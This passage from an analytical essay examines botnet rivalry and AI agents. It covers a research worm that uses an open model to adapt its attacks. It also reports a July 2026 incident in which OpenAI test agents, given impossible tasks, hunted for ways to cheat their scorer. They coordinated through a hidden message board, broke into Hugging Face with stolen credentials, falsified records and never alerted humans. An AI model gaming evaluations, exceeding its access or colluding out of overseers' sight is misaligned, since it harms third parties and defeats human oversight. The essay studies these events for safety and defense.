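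Later botnets seem to have moved into separate niches. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, tracked two of Mirai's descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months and found that only 0.8% of their internet addresses overlapped. The overlap could also have been this low if both botnets targeted the same devices and whichever came first locked the other out. But Hajime had ten ways of breaking in and Mozi had 15, and they shared only four, although the operators of either could have copied the rest from public sources. Böck and colleagues suspect that the operators were avoiding competition. If so, this separation let the two botnets coexist but made each almost useless as a check on the other.

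Competition among botnets also didn't protect the public. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down the control servers of several botnets, including Kimwolf, which mainly infected Android TV boxes. Nokia (2026), which helped with the operation, reports that Kimwolf is no longer active and that record-breaking attacks have slowed. But Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets, and Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) reports that the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

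If 20 equal botnets shared 8.5 million devices, each would have 425,000, less than half the earlier total. That would explain how the largest attacks could shrink while the number of infected devices grew. Many botnets persisted and none dominated, but device owners were worse off. The takedown may not have caused the growth. According to Krebs on Security (2026), rivals had already begun to copy Kimwolf's way of spreading after a security firm exposed it in January.

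Mirai's history shows how rewarding protection can encourage attacks. Two of its three creators ran a company that sold game servers protection against floods of traffic. The company launched such floods itself, then offered to stop them. The rewards in Brin's scheme might likewise lead AI hunters to produce plotters. The FBI traced Mirai's creators, and all three pleaded guilty. They then helped the authorities take down other botnets in exchange for lighter sentences.

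### Software that could not redesign itself

An important limitation of Boudry's natural experiment is that worms and botnets could not redesign themselves. He points out that some viruses mutate their own code, but this mostly changes how they look to antivirus software, not which flaws they can exploit. People have had to make any larger changes. Unit 42 (2026), a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that Kimwolf's developers had added a hidden backup channel to a version of it in response to attempts to shut down its servers in December 2025. Because both sides relied on human programmers, neither could adapt much faster than the other.

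Defenders sometimes lost badly. The WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Both exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed the patch.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that works out its attacks as it spreads. It uses an open model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. When it captures a machine with such a chip, it installs a copy of the model there, which also directs attacks from simpler devices. The team released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines, each with a common weakness. In a week, it gained control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. It also read published security warnings and used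 them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

The worm spread slowly, from one machine to 21 in a week. Its numbers doubled about every 38 hours, though such a small network left little room for growth. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. It also did not redesign itself in the strongest sense, since each new copy ran the same model as its parent. But people stopped earlier worms by repairing one flaw, and that does not stop a worm that can devise another attack when the first one fails. The past record is therefore weaker evidence about AI agents than Boudry suggests.

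### The Hugging Face incident

The most thoroughly documented case of AI agents acting together in real networks dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specified software flaw to obtain a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a software repository they all used, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case involved no self-copying.

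Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated on OpenAI's premises and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They trace the trouble to impossible tasks, which by one estimate make up 30% to 40% of ExploitGym. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to calculate the secret codes but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained as instructed. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the codes alone would have been enough.

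The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this imaginary scorer, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent passed its notes to a successor that had the same task and a larger budget, and the successor assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results because the information would help the other agents. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked, and gained access to internal systems and private data.

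Almost all agents took part at the height of the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is lower partly because it covers everyone who used the board over several days.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One concluded that the task was impossible and reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what others were doing, but none that did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to report and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the board were the proper authority.

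There were exceptions. One agent concluded that another was doing something malicious and decided to stay out of it. A second kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent obeyed. So one agent's objection could restrain another, at least when the other had asked for permission. But the agent that vetoed the email had itself found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

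The agents also had conflicts, mostly over shared tools. They made rules for reserving a tool or blocking a proposal, but sometimes broke them. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another asked the others to wait, but somebody overwrote its work anyway. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began signing messages with cryptographic keys. These disputes were about how to carry out the common project, and settling them made the group more effective.

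Early on July 12, a large share of the attacking agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down, though the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Nothing the agents did to one another ended the attack. OpenAI had tried a cleanup a week earlier, after heavy use by agents caused an outage. It replaced the repository, which erased an earlier message board, and restarted the experiments on July 7. By the next evening, agents had built a new board, since they could still leave messages in the repository and many still had impossible tasks.

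### Peer restraint without rivalry

The incident is strong evidence that agents can't be relied on to restrain their peers just because they recognize that something is wrong. It is much weaker evidence about how rivals would behave, because all the agents came from one company. About 95% ran on the same unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the shared weights discussed earlier may explain some of their agreement. They also had the same goal, and a method of cheating that worked for one would work for the others without any loss to whoever found it. None stood to gain from exposing another, an incentive Brin considers essential.

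OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, according to one of its researchers, and this may have made them more likely to accept assignments from strangers. A test of rivalry would need agents with opposing aims, including some rewarded for accurate reports, and someone to receive those reports. Several agents in July thought they had no one to report to.

The 90% figure does not describe OpenAI's agents in general, either. Tens of thousands were running, and the investigators studied those that had found the message board, often while looking for a way to cheat, so the sample would mostly exclude agents that solved their task honestly or gave up.

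The investigation had other limits. It covered the attack only up to July 13, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had six days on site and could not run the research model themselves. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could remove confidential details, and the investigators admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

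The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze it. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught any. The broad findings are probably sound, because they rest on large numbers of messages and the investigators checked many passages themselves. The count of agents that considered alerting humans is less certain, because the analyzing agents may have missed some.

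### AI in attack and defense

People can use AI agents both to attack networks and to defend them. Guan and colleagues explain that attackers could previously either pay experts a lot to tailor an attack to one target or release a worm that spread cheaply but exploited only a fixed set of flaws. An AI-driven worm can tailor its attacks and still spread cheaply, because it runs on hijacked computers. Companies that sell access to AI models can refuse requests or cut off a customer, but they have no such control over an open model running on a hijacked computer. The worm also doesn't depend on a central server that authorities could seize.

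Defenders could use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their program to search a network for weaknesses and repair them. They also recommend better ways of detecting such worms, and isolating parts of a network from one another to slow the worms' spread.

But knowing about more flaws does not by itself make anyone safer. If the number of known flaws doubled and attackers kept exploiting the same share, they would exploit twice as many.

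Someone has to check each report of a flaw, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can use a published warning to find the flaw. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm able to act on such warnings within days could outpace the fixes at many, perhaps most, organizations.

Attackers and unrepaired flaws are a little like predators and prey, because more known flaws could support more attacks. But for a predator-prey cycle, attackers would also have to decline when flaws became scarce, and flaws would then have to recover. A rise in both would not be enough to show a cycle, since better and cheaper models could increase attacks directly.

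Unlike rabbits, flaws also don't breed. Programmers add new ones whether or not any old ones are left. A flaw may sit in a program for years before anyone notices it, and finding it only makes it known. Repairing it removes it for good on every machine that installs the repair. If AI found and helped repair flaws faster than programmers added them, attackers would gradually run out of easy targets, and there would be no reason to expect a predator-prey cycle. Until then, attackers can use any flaw they learn about before its repair reaches users.

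The response to attacks depends on human decisions. Companies choose how much protection to buy, and governments fund agencies to issue warnings and pursue offenders. In August, more than 100 companies, including competitors such as Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for worse attacks. OpenAI slowed its development of new models while it strengthened its safeguards. AI agents may do much of the searching and repairing, but people decide what those agents work on and whether to install the fixes.

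Police and courts can remove an attacker without taking over the infected machines, which no rival botnet has a reason to do. In May 2026, two months after the botnet takedown, the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man whom prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. But arrests and takedowns leave the vulnerable devices in place for the next operator. Only 9% of the known control servers for Aisuru, another of the targeted botnets, were still active after the March operation. Within four months, the number of known servers had more than doubled from its level before the takedown, according to a public database that gives only a rough count. The number of exposed Android devices of the kind Kimwolf used also fell, then returned to about its level of a year earlier.

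Microsoft could redesign Windows to shut Blaster out because it controlled the software and had customers to keep. Nobody is in quite that position with cheap cameras and routers. Their makers often build on software supplied with the chips and may not know what it contains. Owners generally can't replace the faulty part themselves, and discontinued products don't get repairs. A 2020 US law set security standards for devices the federal government buys, but a labeling program for consumer devices is voluntary. As of July 2026, more than 500,000 machines on the internet were still running Boa, a web server program whose development ended in 2005.
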